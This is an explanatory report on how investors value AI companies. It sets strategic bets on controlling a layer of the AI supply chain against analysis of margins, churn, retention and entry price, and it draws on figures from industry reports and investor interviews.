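# Strategic Value and Financial Discipline in AI Venture Investing, and Whether the Market Is Zero-Sum

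## How investors value young and growing companies

Venture investors buy shares in young companies, most of which fail, hoping that a few will return many times the money invested. Growth-stage investors buy shares in private companies that already have substantial revenue, and they rely more on financial data. Artificial intelligence has blurred the distinction because some AI companies need growth-sized sums before they have anything to sell. Investors disagree about what such companies are worth.

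Some investors look mainly at strategic value, which is the worth of a company's market position apart from its current profit. One such position is control of something other companies depend on. Others look at margins, how many customers leave, and whether the company could survive without new capital, an approach loosely called balance-sheet investing. The choice matters because the sums are large. The National Venture Capital Association, or NVCA (2026), counted $515.8 billion of venture deals in the United States in the first nine months of 2026, with 82.7% of it going to AI companies.

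### Whose money a fund invests

A venture firm mostly invests other people's money. NVCA (2026) describes the standard fund as a limited partnership with a fixed life, typically ten years plus an optional extension of a year or two. The firm is the general partner and picks the companies. The limited partners (pension funds, university endowments, sovereign wealth funds, and offices that manage rich families' money) supply the capital and have no part in day-to-day decisions. The general partner calls for the capital in portions, usually over three to five years, and cash comes back only when a startup is bought by another company or its shares become tradable. Because fees and early failures come before the successes, even a fund that eventually triples its investors' money shows a loss for several years.

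Ten years has become a soft limit on a fund's life. Adam Grosher of the J. Paul Getty Trust, which invests in such funds, has described some that are 15, 18 or even 20 years old and still hold companies he would be happy to keep.

The firm earns an annual fee, typically 2% of the capital its limited partners have committed. It also takes about 20% of the profits, usually after the limited partners have received their capital back plus a return of 8% a year. On a $1 billion fund, a 2% fee comes to $20 million a year, however the investments turn out.

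Very few companies produce most of the profit in venture investing. Suppose a fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies. Ten fail outright, nine return the money invested, and one returns fifty times its cost. The fund collects $295 million on its $100 million, including $250 million from the one winner. NVCA reports that in a typical successful fund, the best one to three investments may return more than all the others combined. In the example, backing a company that fails costs the fund $5 million, while turning down the winner would cost it $250 million in proceeds. This asymmetry explains much of why venture investors tolerate companies that lose money. Even so, the average venture fund returns about as much as a public stock index, and a minority of funds earn a premium over it.

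### From seed round to public offering

A company raises money in rounds, and each round sets a price for the company. If an investor puts $10 million into a company that both sides value at $40 million beforehand, the company is worth $50 million afterwards and the investor owns 20%. Every later round reduces the existing holders' percentage ownership. In NVCA's example, a founder who starts with 100% of the company owns 35% after the third round.

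The rounds are usually called seed, then Series A, B, C and so on. The data company PitchBook (2026) reports that the median American seed round fell from $3.5 million in 2025 to $3 million in the first half of 2026, while the median for every later stage rose. The seed valuation in the table is NVCA's median for 2025.

| Round | Median amount raised | Median valuation before the round | What an investor can examine |
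|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | $3 million | $16 million | The founders, a prototype or early product, the likely size of the market |
| Series A | $19.4 million | $64 million | A product on sale and some evidence of demand |
| Series B | $40 million | $188.3 million | Meaningful revenue, and customers who have had time to leave |
| Series C | $74 million | $546 million | A longer revenue record and the cost of expanding |
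| Series D and later | $150 million | $2.03 billion | An established business; the open question is how large it can become |

Seed investors have almost no financial data to base a valuation on, and a deal can close in days. By Series D, investors have years of accounts, and they set a price assuming that most of what the accounts show will continue. In *The State of Consumer AI*, Bellomo and Waldock (2026) measured how risk and return change across these stages for companies that sell AI products to consumers. They found failure rates of 16.1% at seed, 2.9% at Series B and 1% at Series D and later, with annualized returns of 93.4%, 63.5% and 22.3%. The seed return doesn't represent what an ordinary seed investor earned, because a single exit produced 85.6% of the seed payout according to their chart, and all of it according to their text. The failure rates also look low for venture investing,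 possibly because many of the companies are still young.

Late investors have less room for error on price. The median stake that investors buy at Series D or later fell from 13.3% in 2016 to 6.2% in 2025. In an example from Bellomo and Waldock, an investor pays $300 million for 6% of a $5 billion company. If later rounds dilute the stake to about 4%, the company must sell for $15 billion for the investor to double the money. Anyone who buys in at $5 billion and suffers the same dilution needs the same sale price, whatever the size of their stake, so the problem is the high entry price rather than the small stake that Bellomo and Waldock blame. This is a good reason for a growth-stage investor to spend weeks on the accounts.

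The last step for a successful company is a sale or an initial public offering, in which it lists its shares on a stock exchange and must publish audited accounts. Sales are far more common. NVCA counted 1,463 American exits in 2025, of which 1,396 were acquisitions and 49 were public offerings. The companies that went public took a median of 7.85 years from their first venture money, a record. About two-thirds of those that private investors had valued at $1 billion or more went public below their last private valuation.

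Private valuations can also mislead in other ways. Investors usually buy preferred shares, which pay out before the common shares held by founders and employees, but the headline valuation is calculated as if every share were the newest preferred kind. The finance researchers Gornall and Strebulaev, whose work NVCA cites, found that such valuations overstate fair value by roughly 50%. Round sizes can mislead too. Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, raised $65 billion in the second quarter of 2026, but investors had committed $15 billion of that earlier, according to PitchBook.

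### The four layers of the AI supply chain

Investors commonly sort AI companies by layer. The first layer is chip companies, of which Nvidia is the best-known supplier of the processors that train and run AI models. Cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and the newer CoreWeave put those chips in data centers and rent them out. Foundation-model companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and France's Mistral, rent or build computing capacity to train foundation models, which are large AI models that learn from broad data and can serve many tasks. They sell access to the models or products built on them. Application companies sell products that run largely on models, often rented from someone else. The usual example is Cursor, a coding tool for professional programmers. SpaceX announced in the first half of 2026 that it would buy the company for $60 billion.

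Some companies work in more than one layer, and Google works in all four. OpenAI and Anthropic sell their own applications, ChatGPT and Claude Code, in competition with customers who rent their models. Cursor has moved from applications into models. In *Bitter Lessons in Venture vs Growth*, a February 2026 episode of the Latent Space podcast, Martin Casado said Cursor had built a coding model close to the best available for a hundredth of the usual cost or less. Casado is a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm that owns shares in Cursor. Nvidia owns stakes in CoreWeave and Mistral and also sells them chips.

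The layers of the AI industry matter to valuation because an investor who funds years of losses is often betting that the company will eventually control one. In 2025, most American venture money for AI went into chips, cloud computing and models, and NVCA judged the application layer comparatively underfunded.

### The financial measures

A handful of terms recur whenever investors discuss an AI company's finances.

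- Compute is the processing capacity that a company needs to train and run models.
- Inference cost is the cost of running a trained model to answer users.
- Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, which for an AI product includes inference.
- Churn is the share of customers or revenue that a company loses in a period.
- Net revenue retention is what last year's customers pay now, counting upgrades and losses, as a share of what they paid then.
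- Run-rate revenue is recent revenue scaled up to a full year, so $10 million last month becomes $120 million even if the company has never had such a year.

"Balance-sheet investing" is a poor name for the use of these figures. A balance sheet lists what a company owns and owes on a given day. Gross margin comes from the income statement, and churn and net revenue retention come from customer records that outsiders seldom see. The balance sheet does show the company's remaining cash and its debt, which matter a good deal in judging whether it could survive without another funding round.

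### How AI blurred the stages

Casado told Latent Space that an investor in a Series A or B round used to write a check for $20 million to $60 million. He and Sarah Wang, a growth investor at the same firm, now work on rounds of $100 million to $1 billion for companies that often have no revenue. Wang considers these early-stage investments because they are still bets on a technical founder, but the founder needs growth-scale resources from the first day. About 80% of the money typically goes to compute.

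That brings in chip and cloud companies alongside the funds, and their part of the round comes with a large compute contract that can take months to negotiate. A company perhaps six months old has to settle whether its supplier will take shares in exchange for compute, and whether it will help sell the product. Both partners have an interest in presenting such rounds as sound, since their firm has backed several companies that raise them, including the model companies Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines and World Labs.

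Later deals nevertheless fit their description. In *Our Seed Round*, Dean (2026) announced that Discovery Loop, the AI research company he runs, had raised $1.2 billion three months after its launch, with a team of 43. The amount was 400 times the median seed round. Two venture firms led the round, and Alphabet, Google's parent, joined them. In July 2026, Nvidia took a substantial stake in Safe Superintelligence, which had no product. According to Dina (2026) in *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute*, Safe Superintelligence said the money would let it increase its compute tenfold within a year.

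When a cloud company buys shares in a model company, the model company may commit much of the cash to renting the cloud company's machines, and the cloud company records the rent as revenue. NVCA cites industry estimates that up to 30% of the value of AI deals in 2025 involved some version of this arrangement. The machines are real and do real work, but an investor who treats either the size of the round or the cloud company's sales as evidence of outside demand will count some of the same dollars twice.

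Most startups never raise a round this large. In 2025, deals of $100 million or more made up 3.2% of American venture deals but 67% of the money invested. Large funds also hold a growing share of the capital that venture firms have raised and not yet invested. According to PitchBook's *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025), funds of at least $500 million held 58.7% of it, up from 39.9% a decade earlier.

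Venture investors disagree about whether funds should be that large. Roelof Botha of the venture firm Sequoia has argued that each year produces a fixed number of winning companies and that too much capital is chasing them. Torenberg (2026), in *The Case for Scaling Venture*, replied that about 150 companies a year now reach $100 million in revenue, up from about 15 in the past, and that the best of them need very large sums from the start. Torenberg works at Andreessen Horowitz, a venture firm that earns more in fees when its funds are larger. His count is a fair answer to the claim that the number of winners is fixed, but it does not show how many of the 150 make money or at what price his firm could invest in them.

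### The venture partner and the growth partner

Casado and Wang gave separate answers on the podcast when asked how anyone could value World Labs, which builds models that generate three-dimensional scenes. Casado estimated that a freelancer might charge $4,000 to $10,000 to reproduce a room in 3D, and a professional studio about $30,000. If a model can do it from a single picture for less than a dollar, the cost of something that film and game makers already buy falls by a factor of several thousand, and cost reductions on that scale have created very large companies before. He called this "strategic dreaming." His estimate leaves out World Labs' own customers, prices and margins. It also does not show that World Labs would keep the savings, rather than a rival or the film makers themselves.

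Wang told Latent Space that a growth investor's ordinary work includes calculating cohort retention from a company's raw customer file. This means grouping customers by when they signed up, then checking how many in each group are still paying months later. Her team used to do this by hand, but had recently watched an AI tool do it correctly in seconds.

On World Labs, though, she began with the founders' records rather than financial analysis. She added that her firm does not consider the market zero-sum, meaning that one company's gain need not equal the others' losses. When she then discussed revenue, it was mostly that of other companies. At the model companies she had seen, sales tended to follow quickly once the technology improved, and one that she would not name had reached tens of millions of dollars in revenue within weeks of releasing its product. Investors can measure cohort retention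 only after customers have had time to leave, and these companies may have no such customers when they raise their first several hundred million dollars.

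## The case for funding losses to control a layer of the technology

Investors who put hundreds of millions of dollars into a company without customers are paying for a position they expect it to hold later. The AI Corner, a newsletter that summarized an August 2026 interview with Casado, told investors to consider what a company controls that others need, and not to call it overvalued on its finances alone. The advice suits Casado's firm and the newsletter's sponsor, which sells access to startup deals. Still, the argument behind it is serious, and Casado and Wang have set out most of its steps in public.

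### From funding to a better model and back

Application companies that rent a model depend on its owner for quality, price and supply, and the owner can see which of them are growing. Casado described to Latent Space a model company that earns a gross margin of 60% to 80% by renting out its model. He said that if it can raise more money than all its customers combined, it can build rival products and outspend every one of them, even if its model is far from good at everything. He called this an open question, but an investor who thinks this will probably happen has a reason to fund the model company through years of losses.

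Casado argues that a small startup can now put far more money to use than it once could. In a podcast discussion that the Chinese news site 凤凰网 covered in *知名风投a16z* (2026), he imagined giving one $1 billion at different dates. Twenty years ago, a team of ten would have bought some servers and run out of things to buy. Ten years ago, it would have hired engineers, but past a certain point extra engineers slow a software project down. Today, a team of 20 can spend the whole sum usefully because most of it goes to compute. He told the interviewer in August that a team of about 20 had built one very famous model, which he didn't name, at a cost of probably more than $2 billion.

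Steven Sinofsky, speaking on the same podcast, pointed out that capital had been the bottleneck in computing before. For the industry's first 30 or 40 years, anyone who wanted to use a computer first had to get hold of one. Engineering talent became the bottleneck later. His history supports Casado's description of the present, but it also suggests that the advantage of having the most money can be temporary.

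Wang described the rest of the loop to Latent Space. A company raises money and spends it on compute, which produces a better model. It puts the model into its own application, such as ChatGPT or Claude Code, and gains users quickly, perhaps by charging them less than they cost to serve. It then raises a larger round while its growth is most impressive, and starts again. Andreessen Horowitz's *AI's Capital Flywheel* (2026) presented the conversation as an account of something new in venture capital. An ordinary software company spends much of the money it raises on sales and marketing, whereas these companies spend it on research and rely largely on the better product to attract customers.

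This argument depends on scaling laws, the observed pattern that models improve as developers train them with more compute and data. Wang said investors can trace dollars to outcomes provided that these laws hold. She and Casado had made the same assumption in *The Economic Case for Generative AI and Foundation Models*, where they wrote that their whole case depended on AI continuing to scale (Casado and Wang, 2023). In February 2026, she saw no slowdown in the models' progress.

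Continued scaling is necessary for the loop, but even a company with many users can drop out if it cannot pay for the next stage of research. Character.AI, which let people chat with invented characters, had more than 3 million daily users on the web nine months after launch, and active users averaged over two hours a day. Andreessen Horowitz invested in January 2023. In August 2024 Character.AI licensed its technology to Google, and its founder, Noam Shazeer, returned there to work. Wang's explanation was that the product and long-term research competed for the same scarce processors, and that a startup that cannot raise enough for both cannot keep the loop going.

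Casado himself worries that many model companies are "borrowing against the future." They earn more from a model than they spent training it, but less than they are spending to train the next one. Suppose each of a company's models costs three times as much as the one before and earns back twice its training cost a year later. The company spends $1 billion in its first year. In the second it earns $2 billion and spends $3 billion, and in the third it earns $6 billion and spends $9 billion. Every model makes money, yet the annual shortfall grows from $1 billion in the second year to $3 billion in the third and $9 billion in the fourth.

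If the company skipped the fourth year's training, it would collect $18 billion against accumulated shortfalls of $5 billion. That would be an excellent investment if customers kept paying for a model that competitors may be about to surpass, but Casado thinks models have short lives. He expects the borrowing to end at some point and doesn't know what the market will look like when it does. He added that a fall in the price of compute might rescue the companies before then.

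### Giving up margin while users are choosing

At one stage of the loop, the company may sell below cost, a choice Casado defends separately. In an interview summarized by 20VC (2025), he rejected the claim that AI applications will always have negative margins. He argued that founders who can raise money cheaply have to choose between margin and distribution while the market is still forming, and that users they fail to win in that period will never pay them anything. He also expected brand to matter more than usual because so many people are choosing an AI product for the first time, and most of them will choose whichever becomes a household name, at least until growth slows.

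Losing money to win users early, in a land grab, is worthwhile only if enough of them stay. Suppose a company loses $100 on each new user, and each user who stays later brings in $300 of gross profit. If 40% stay, the company earns an average of $120 per user acquired, which more than covers the loss. If only 30% stay, it earns $90, which does not. The company cannot know how many will stay during the land grab, because low prices give users little reason to leave.

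Casado thinks AI subsidies are easier to manage than older kinds of marketing. Companies used to argue about the value of events and advertisements, whereas an AI company decides how much usage to give away and watches how many people sign up. He said in the August interview that the losses are concentrated in the heaviest 5% of users, and that suppliers keep tightening account limits to contain those losses.

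He also described how organized groups in China abuse the subsidy. They sign up for a $200 monthly plan, use up the month's allowance in three days, then cancel and collect a refund for the remaining 27, so they pay about $20 for a full month of service. These accounts would look like growth on a chart of sign-ups, but the supplier gains no lasting customers from them. His argument for giving up margin is sound if the subsidy reaches people who will later pay full price, so growth alone does not support it.

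### What a cheaper 3D scene is worth

Casado's valuation method is easiest to follow in the case of World Labs. He compares the cost of a handmade 3D scene, which is thousands of dollars, with that of a generated one, which is less than a dollar. In a 2023 essay, Casado and Wang had used the same method for images. A model could make an image for about a tenth of a cent, 100,000 times cheaper than a designer's work at $100 or more. Casado and Wang compared this change to how the microchip lowered the cost of computing and the internet lowered the cost of distribution.

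A fall in cost can shrink a market as well as enlarge it. If studios buy 100,000 3D scenes a year at $10,000 each, they spend $1 billion. At $1 a scene, they would have to buy a billion scenes a year to spend as much. Casado and Wang expect roughly that to happen. They rely on the Jevons paradox, in which total spending on something rises when it becomes cheaper because people find so many new uses for it, as happened with computing. For total spending on 3D scenes to rise, use would have to grow more than ten-thousandfold, or a seller would have to be able to charge much more than $1 because no competitor offers the same thing.

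*Fei-Fei Li's World Labs Secures $1 Billion for Physical AI Vision* (The AI Track) reported that World Labs raised $230 million at a $1 billion valuation in September 2024 and was discussing a valuation of about $5 billion in January 2026. The company raised $1 billion the following month without disclosing the valuation. *AMD acquires startup cofounded by 'godmother of AI' Fei-Fei Li* (Oreskovic, 2026) reported that the chip company AMD agreed in September 2026 to buy World Labs for $8.2 billion in AMD stock.

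If those valuations are right, and no other new shares diluted the holders, the 2024 investors would receive 6.5 to 7 times their money. Those who invested seven months before the sale would receive about 1.4 to 1.6 times, depending on whether the $5 billion valuation included the new cash. The deal still needs regulators' approval.

That is a good result for Casado's firm, but it doesn't confirm his reasoning about scenes for films and games. World Labs (2026) attributed the sale to its work with AMD on running models efficiently on AMD's chips and to its wish to get closer to the hardware. Its announcement gives no revenue figure. AMD was buying researchers and technology that could help it compete with Nvidia in robotics and self-driving cars. Although World Labs didn't come to control a layer, it was worth $8.2 billion to a company in a different layer, which can be just as good for an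 investor.

### How the entry price changes the odds

The strategic argument is about how large a company might become. An investor also has to ask how likely that outcome must be to justify the price, and the answer differs greatly between early and late rounds.

Suppose an investor pays $50 million for 10% of a company, and later rounds dilute the stake to 5%. If the company ends up worth $100 billion, the stake is worth $5 billion, or 100 times its cost. If we ignore the time value of money and assume that every other outcome returns nothing, the investor needs a 1% chance of success to break even. An investor who pays $1 billion for the same 10%, with the same dilution, gets back only five times the cost and so needs a 20% chance.

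The break-even chance does not depend on the size of the check. It equals the company's valuation just after the round, divided by the product of its final value and the fraction of the stake left after dilution. In the cheap round, the valuation is $500 million, the final value is $100 billion, and half the stake is left, so the chance is 0.5 ÷ (100 × 0.5), or 1%. The table applies the formula to other entry prices, assuming the same dilution.

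| Valuation just after the round | Payoff if the company reaches $100 billion | Break-even chance at $100 billion | Break-even chance at $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 100 times | 1% | 0.1% |
| $4.53 billion | 11 times | 9% | 0.9% |
| $10 billion | 5 times | 20% | 2% |
| $50 billion | 1 time | 100% | 10% |

The $4.53 billion row uses a real entry price. Advanced Machine Intelligence, a Paris company less than three months old, raised $1.03 billion in a seed round at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). By this arithmetic, its investors needed a chance nine times as high as the one needed by the buyer in the first row.

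Defenders of high prices usually point to the right-hand column, where a company that could be worth $1 trillion needs only a 2% chance of getting there to justify a $10 billion valuation. The AI Corner described Anthropic as approaching $1 trillion in August 2026. The argument is fair but incomplete. A company is less likely to reach $1 trillion than $100 billion, so an investor who assumes the larger outcome must also assume a lower probability. One company's success gives little indication of how much lower that probability should be for a new company.

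The break-even chance also falls if failures return some money and rises if investors have to wait for the payoff. Investors often recover some money from a failure because large companies buy struggling startups for their staff. Casado told Latent Space that such purchases had reached historic levels and had often been good outcomes for investors. If every failure returned half the money, the break-even chance in the $10 billion round would fall from 20% to about 11%. Without any recovery, an investor who wants 15% a year and has to wait eight years needs three times the payoff, which raises the break-even chance from 20% to about 61%.

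The funding loop also increases dilution. Five further rounds that each sell 13% of the company cut an early stake in half, and a company that must train ever more expensive models may need more than five. The early investor loses least when each round is priced much higher than the last, so backers have another reason to want visible growth.

Some investors compare a stake in a model company to a call option, which is the right to buy something later at a price fixed today. The option's holder can lose only what they paid for it, while the possible gain has no limit, so uncertainty makes the option more valuable. Similarly, an investor in a model company can lose no more than the investment, and in the best case the company might take over a large part of the work that people now do for wages.

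This explains why uncertainty about the future of AI attracts venture investors. The price still matters, since people can overpay for options too. The option also has an advantage over shares, because its holder can wait for good news and then buy at the old price, whereas a shareholder who wants to invest more after a successful model usually has to pay the new valuation.

### Investors who also sell the compute

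Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia can rationally pay more than a venture fund for the same shares, because an investment may also bring them a customer. Suppose a chip company invests the $1 billion from the example above, and the startup spends $800 million of it on the chip company's products, which cost $300 million to make. The chip company earns $500 million in gross profit, so its stake effectively costs $500 million. Its break-even chance is therefore 10%, compared with 20% for a fund that invested on the same terms.

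The chip company gets this discount only on sales it would not otherwise have made. Casado defends circular funding, in which a supplier finances its own customer. He told Latent Space that the danger in the internet boom was fiber-optic cable that companies had laid with investors' money and nobody used. Even that glut lasted only about four years, he said, and today there are no "dark GPUs," meaning idle processors. But if he is right, a chip company could have sold the same processors to someone else, so its investment has brought it little extra profit.

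A busy processor is also weaker evidence of demand than it may seem. Startups use much of the compute they buy with a funding round for training, so investors' money can keep a processor busy before any customer has paid for the result. Casado's point shows that the industry has avoided the particular waste of the fiber boom, but customers may still never cover the cost.

Suppliers also have reasons to invest that a fund does not share. Microsoft built OpenAI's models into Office and its coding products. AMD took part in World Labs' February round, and engineers from both companies worked on AMD's chips before AMD bought the whole business. The software company Autodesk invested $200 million in that round and became an adviser to World Labs, according to Reuters in *AI pioneer Fei-Fei Li's World Labs raises $1 billion in funding* (2026). For AMD, better software for its processors could be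 worth having even if the shares had lost money. A supplier's participation is therefore not proof of a fair price for a fund, because the price may be fair only for the supplier.

### Control when customers can switch

A company that controls a layer of the technology should be able to raise its prices or favor its own products without losing most of its customers. Model companies have some of that power. Casado noted that they can subsidize their own coding tools while charging the makers of competing tools more for model access. He called this delicate, since those competitors are also customers, but operating-system and cloud companies did the same earlier.

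Leonis Newsletter's *Zero or Hero*, written by a venture investor in 2025, argues that such power is fragile. In its account, customers can easily switch model suppliers because the technical interfaces are so similar. Open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, limit what other suppliers can charge. A model company that falls behind them reaches a "zero-value threshold," where only its staff and equipment are worth anything.

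Leonis values a company by multiplying its recurring revenue by an ordinary software multiple, then by one minus a displacement risk between 0 and 1. With $1 billion of revenue and a multiple of 15, a company with a risk of 0.1 is worth $13.5 billion. If an open-weight competitor catches up and the risk rises to 0.8, the company is worth $3 billion with the same revenue.

The weak point is the risk figure, because the analyst has to choose it by judgment. Leonis based its estimates partly on the finding that open-weight models had matched closed ones after 5 to 22 months. It also reported that more than 80% of enterprises mostly used open models or planned to switch to them once they performed as well as closed ones. Leonis also has a financial interest, since it owns part of Unify.ai, which helps developers move between models.

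Customers don't always do what they plan. Casado said in August 2026 that models had proved "a lot stickier than people assumed." A company that has prepaid for credits, signed a contract and connected its software to one supplier seldom switches. Leonis had partly conceded this, saying that deep integration of the kind Microsoft offers could lower the displacement risk by 0.1 or 0.2.

Market shares a year later look better for the leading companies than Leonis expected. According to *Engineering at Machine Speed*, a 2026 page on the investor Tomasz Tunguz's blog, Anthropic held 94% of the premium end of the market and OpenAI 81% of the low end across more than 10,000 enterprises. Shares that high suggest that customers don't treat the products as interchangeable. They are weaker evidence of what would happen if another company had the better model. Customers have moved in large numbers before.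 Leonis reported that OpenAI lost 16 points of market share between 2023 and 2024 while Anthropic gained 12.

Casado guessed that the large labs would keep about 80% of the money spent on models, while smaller suppliers and open models would process 60% of the tokens, the units of text in which the industry measures usage. The large labs would then process the other 40%, at an average price per token about six times everyone else's. A premium of that size would be strong evidence of control if it lasted beyond about 2028, when he expects the chip shortage to ease. Today's premium is harder to interpret because some customers may be paying for scarce capacity.

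Andreessen Horowitz has invested on both sides of this question. It backed model companies, which benefit when customers stay, and OpenRouter, which makes it easier to leave by sending each request to a suitable model from any of several suppliers. Stripe, the payments company, agreed in August 2026 to buy OpenRouter for more than $7 billion, evidently expecting customers to keep using several models. Dotan (2026), in *A16z's Martin Casado*, put Andreessen Horowitz's return at more than 50 times its investment in two years.

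### What would count against the thesis

Wang's assumption about scaling is the clearest condition a defender of the strategy has stated. If spending more on compute stopped producing better models, the loop would break at its first step. She did not say how small an improvement, from how large a training run, would change her mind. Casado has said the loop also ends when a company cannot raise its next round. That is true, but by then the investors in the previous round have already lost money.

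The claim about control is harder to test. Casado told Latent Space that nobody knows which of two futures is coming. In one, a few general models absorb everything built on top of them. In the other, competitors quickly match each new model and the market splits into many specialized products. A large fund can sensibly hold shares that would do well in either case, but its profits would not then prove that control of the model layer made the investments valuable.

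SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026. In *Cursor + SpaceXAI*, Wang, Bornstein and Casado (2026) asked whether investors should back the smartest team, the one with the most compute or the one that improves its product fastest, and answered in the subtitle that the fastest wins. Six months earlier, Casado had thought it possible that the company with the most capital would take everything. The sale can support either view, because Cursor did extremely well as an application company without owning the layer beneath it, but did so by selling itself to a company with far more compute.

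Some of Casado's other remarks don't seem to allow for the common mistake of paying too much. The 20VC summary reports him saying that "the one sin is not playing the game," and the podcast's own page, *Martin Casado on Anthropic vs OpenAI* (2025), lists among its topics the idea that the only sin in venture is backing the wrong winner. But an investor can back the right winner and still lose money. Someone who buys at a $60 billion valuation, loses half the stake to dilution and sees the company reach $100 billion gets back 83 cents on the dollar.

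A venture investor might answer that nobody can say in advance what would disprove a bet on a single unusual company, so the proper test is a fund's record over many such bets. This is partly right, because venture returns depend on a few companies that looked unreasonable at the start. But a fund's record takes ten years or more to establish, and the largest AI companies may raise several rounds in a single year. Before each round, their investors could at least write down what the next model should be able to do for the money and how much customers should be willing to pay for it.

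## The case for judging AI companies by margins and churn

A growth-stage investor starts with a company's existing customers, using its payment records to work out how long they stay, what they cost to serve and how much the company spent to win them. If these figures are good, the company can probably grow its way to a profit. Otherwise, each new customer may add to the losses.

### What a customer is worth

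A cohort table shows high churn that total revenue can hide. In the example below, a company wins 50% more new customers each month than the month before, but loses half of its customers every month.

| Signed up in | Paying in January | Paying in February | Paying in March | Paying in April |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 1,000 | 500 | 250 | 125 |
| February | | 1,500 | 750 | 375 |
| March | | | 2,250 | 1,125 |
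| April | | | | 3,375 |
| Total | 1,000 | 2,000 | 3,250 | 5,000 |

A chart of total customers would show fivefold growth in three months. But if sign-ups stayed at 3,375 a month, the total would level off at 6,750. If sign-ups stopped after April, 1,250 customers would remain by June.

The investor then calculates gross margin, after checking that the company has counted every cost of serving its customers. OnlyCFO's *Answering the AI Gross Margin Debate*, a newsletter post on company finance, lists these costs as inference, fees to outside model suppliers, hosting, customer support and the engineers who keep the service running. OnlyCFO has often seen companies put AI costs under research and development instead. If a company collects $100 and spends $15 on hosting and support and $40 on inference, its gross margin is 45%. If it moves $30 of the inference into the research budget, it reports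 75%, though its total costs are the same. Casado and Bornstein (2020), in *The New Business of AI (and How It's Different From Traditional Software)*, had already told founders not to let variable costs "hide in R&D."

Wages for staff who check or correct the AI's work also belong in the cost of sales. Bain Capital Ventures' *Gross Margin is a BS Metric* argues that some of this labor is an investment, because it produces data that later lets the company automate the task. The firm proposes a sensible test, which is whether the human time needed per unit of work falls over time. If it doesn't, the company is partly a services business and will keep the margins of one.

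Losing money overall is different from losing money on each sale. Nearly all venture-funded software companies have a negative net margin for years because they spend heavily on research and marketing, but revenue can grow to cover that spending. If a company has a negative gross margin, its customers pay less than it costs to serve them. Growth alone can't fix that, so the company has to raise prices or cut the cost of delivery.

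Suppose a company's customers were paying $1 million a month a year ago. Since then, customers who paid $200,000 of that have left, others have moved to cheaper plans and pay $50,000 less, and the rest have upgraded and pay $300,000 more. The company now collects $1.05 million a month from the same group, so its net revenue retention is 105%. Its gross revenue retention, which ignores upgrades, is 75%. The company has grown without a new customer, but it depends on the remaining customers continuing to buy more. Investors pay a lot for high net retention. McKinsey's *The net revenue retention advantage* examined more than 100 business software companies between 2019 and 2024. The most highly valued quarter had a median value of 24 times revenue, compared with 5 times for the lowest quarter, and performed better, particularly on net retention.

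A standard formula combines margin and churn into the gross profit a company can expect from a customer before the customer leaves:

Lifetime value = monthly revenue × gross margin ÷ monthly churn

The average customer stays for one divided by the monthly churn rate, so a company that loses 1% of its customers a month keeps them for an average of 100 months, and one that loses 5% keeps them for 20. A customer who pays $100 a month is worth $7,500 to a company with a 75% gross margin and 1% churn (100 × 0.75 ÷ 0.01), but $900 to one with a 45% margin and 5% churn (100 × 0.45 ÷ 0.05). Churn accounts for most of the difference. Raising the weaker company's margin to 75% would increase the customer's value to $1,500, while cutting its churn to 1% would increase it to $4,500.

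If both companies spend $600 on marketing and sales to win each customer, the stronger one gets back 12.5 times its money and the weaker one 1.5 times. The weaker company takes about 21 months to recover what it spent on a group of customers. Dividing $600 by $45 a month gives only about 13 months, but nearly half of the customers will have left by then.

Kyle Poyar, an analyst who has surveyed nearly 5,000 private software companies over nine years, considers this payback period and net retention the two strongest predictors of lasting, profitable growth. *The 2025 SaaS Benchmarks report* (2025), published in his newsletter Growth Unhinged, shows that companies in the latest survey that did well on both grew by an average of 71%, compared with 10% for those that did badly on both. Both measures may partly reflect the same cause, because a product that people badly want is easy to sell and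 hard to give up.

The lifetime value formula is exact only when churn stays constant, which it rarely does. If half of a cohort leaves after one month and the rest then leave at 1% a month, the average customer stays about 51 months. An investor who measured churn in the first month would estimate an average stay of two months, and one who measured it in the second year would estimate 100. This is the practical reason for following each cohort separately.

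### Why AI revenue needs extra care

Every request to an AI product uses compute, so heavier use raises the vendor's costs, while it adds almost nothing to the cost of providing ordinary subscription software. In 2020, Casado and Bornstein estimated that AI companies often spent a quarter or more of their revenue on cloud services and had gross margins of 50% to 60%. Comparable software companies had margins of 60% to 80% or more. The AI figures came from interviews with founders rather than company accounts.

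The cost of serving a customer can also rise when the customer asks for nothing new. ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI Report* (2026) describes an automated workflow that a company budgeted at ten cents a run. The cost passed $1.50 as the AI agents retried and corrected their own work. The company used the workflow internally, but a supplier selling the same work at a fixed price would have had to absorb the increase.

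A few heavy users can account for most of the cost. Suppose 100 subscribers each pay $20 a month. Ninety-five of them cost $8 each to serve and five cost $200 each. Inference then takes $1,760 of the $2,000 in revenue, leaving a gross margin of 12%. If the company caps the five heavy users at $50 of compute each, its margin rises to about 50%. Without a cap, the company loses more the longer a heavy user stays. At a loss of $180 a month, each heavy user has a lifetime value of minus $3,600 if monthly churn is 5% and minus $18,000 if it is 1%.

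Some revenue that looks recurring is payment for a trial. Poyar explains in *The AI churn wave* that ordinary software companies can afford to offer long free trials, while AI companies, which pay for every request, charge almost immediately. He also describes contracts that let customers leave after three months, and says 70% to 80% of them do. A company that signed $10 million of such contracts and reported all of it as annual revenue might keep $2 million to $3 million. Poyar would count revenue as serious only once a customer has paid at least $250. The threshold is arbitrary, but he is clearly right to separate trial revenue from the rest.

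Margins at AI companies can also change so quickly that a single quarter's figure is a poor guide to the business. *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* (Constantin, 2026) reported that model costs drove the gross margin of Harvey, which sells AI tools to lawyers, from about 50% to minus 50% by June. The margin turned positive again after Harvey built its own model on Kimi K3, a Chinese model. Dadalogue's *Involution* cites a report in The Information that margins at Replit, a coding company, ranged from minus 14% to 36% within a few months.

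### What companies report about their margins

The investment firm ICONIQ polled about 300 executives at software companies in December 2025. According to Upstarts Media's *Exclusive Data* (2026), the average gross margin on their AI products was 41% in 2024 and 45% in 2025, and they projected 52% for 2026. For application products alone, the figures were 33%, 38% and a projected 45%. ICONIQ's *2026 State of AI* (2026) says that some respondents were from companies ICONIQ had invested in.

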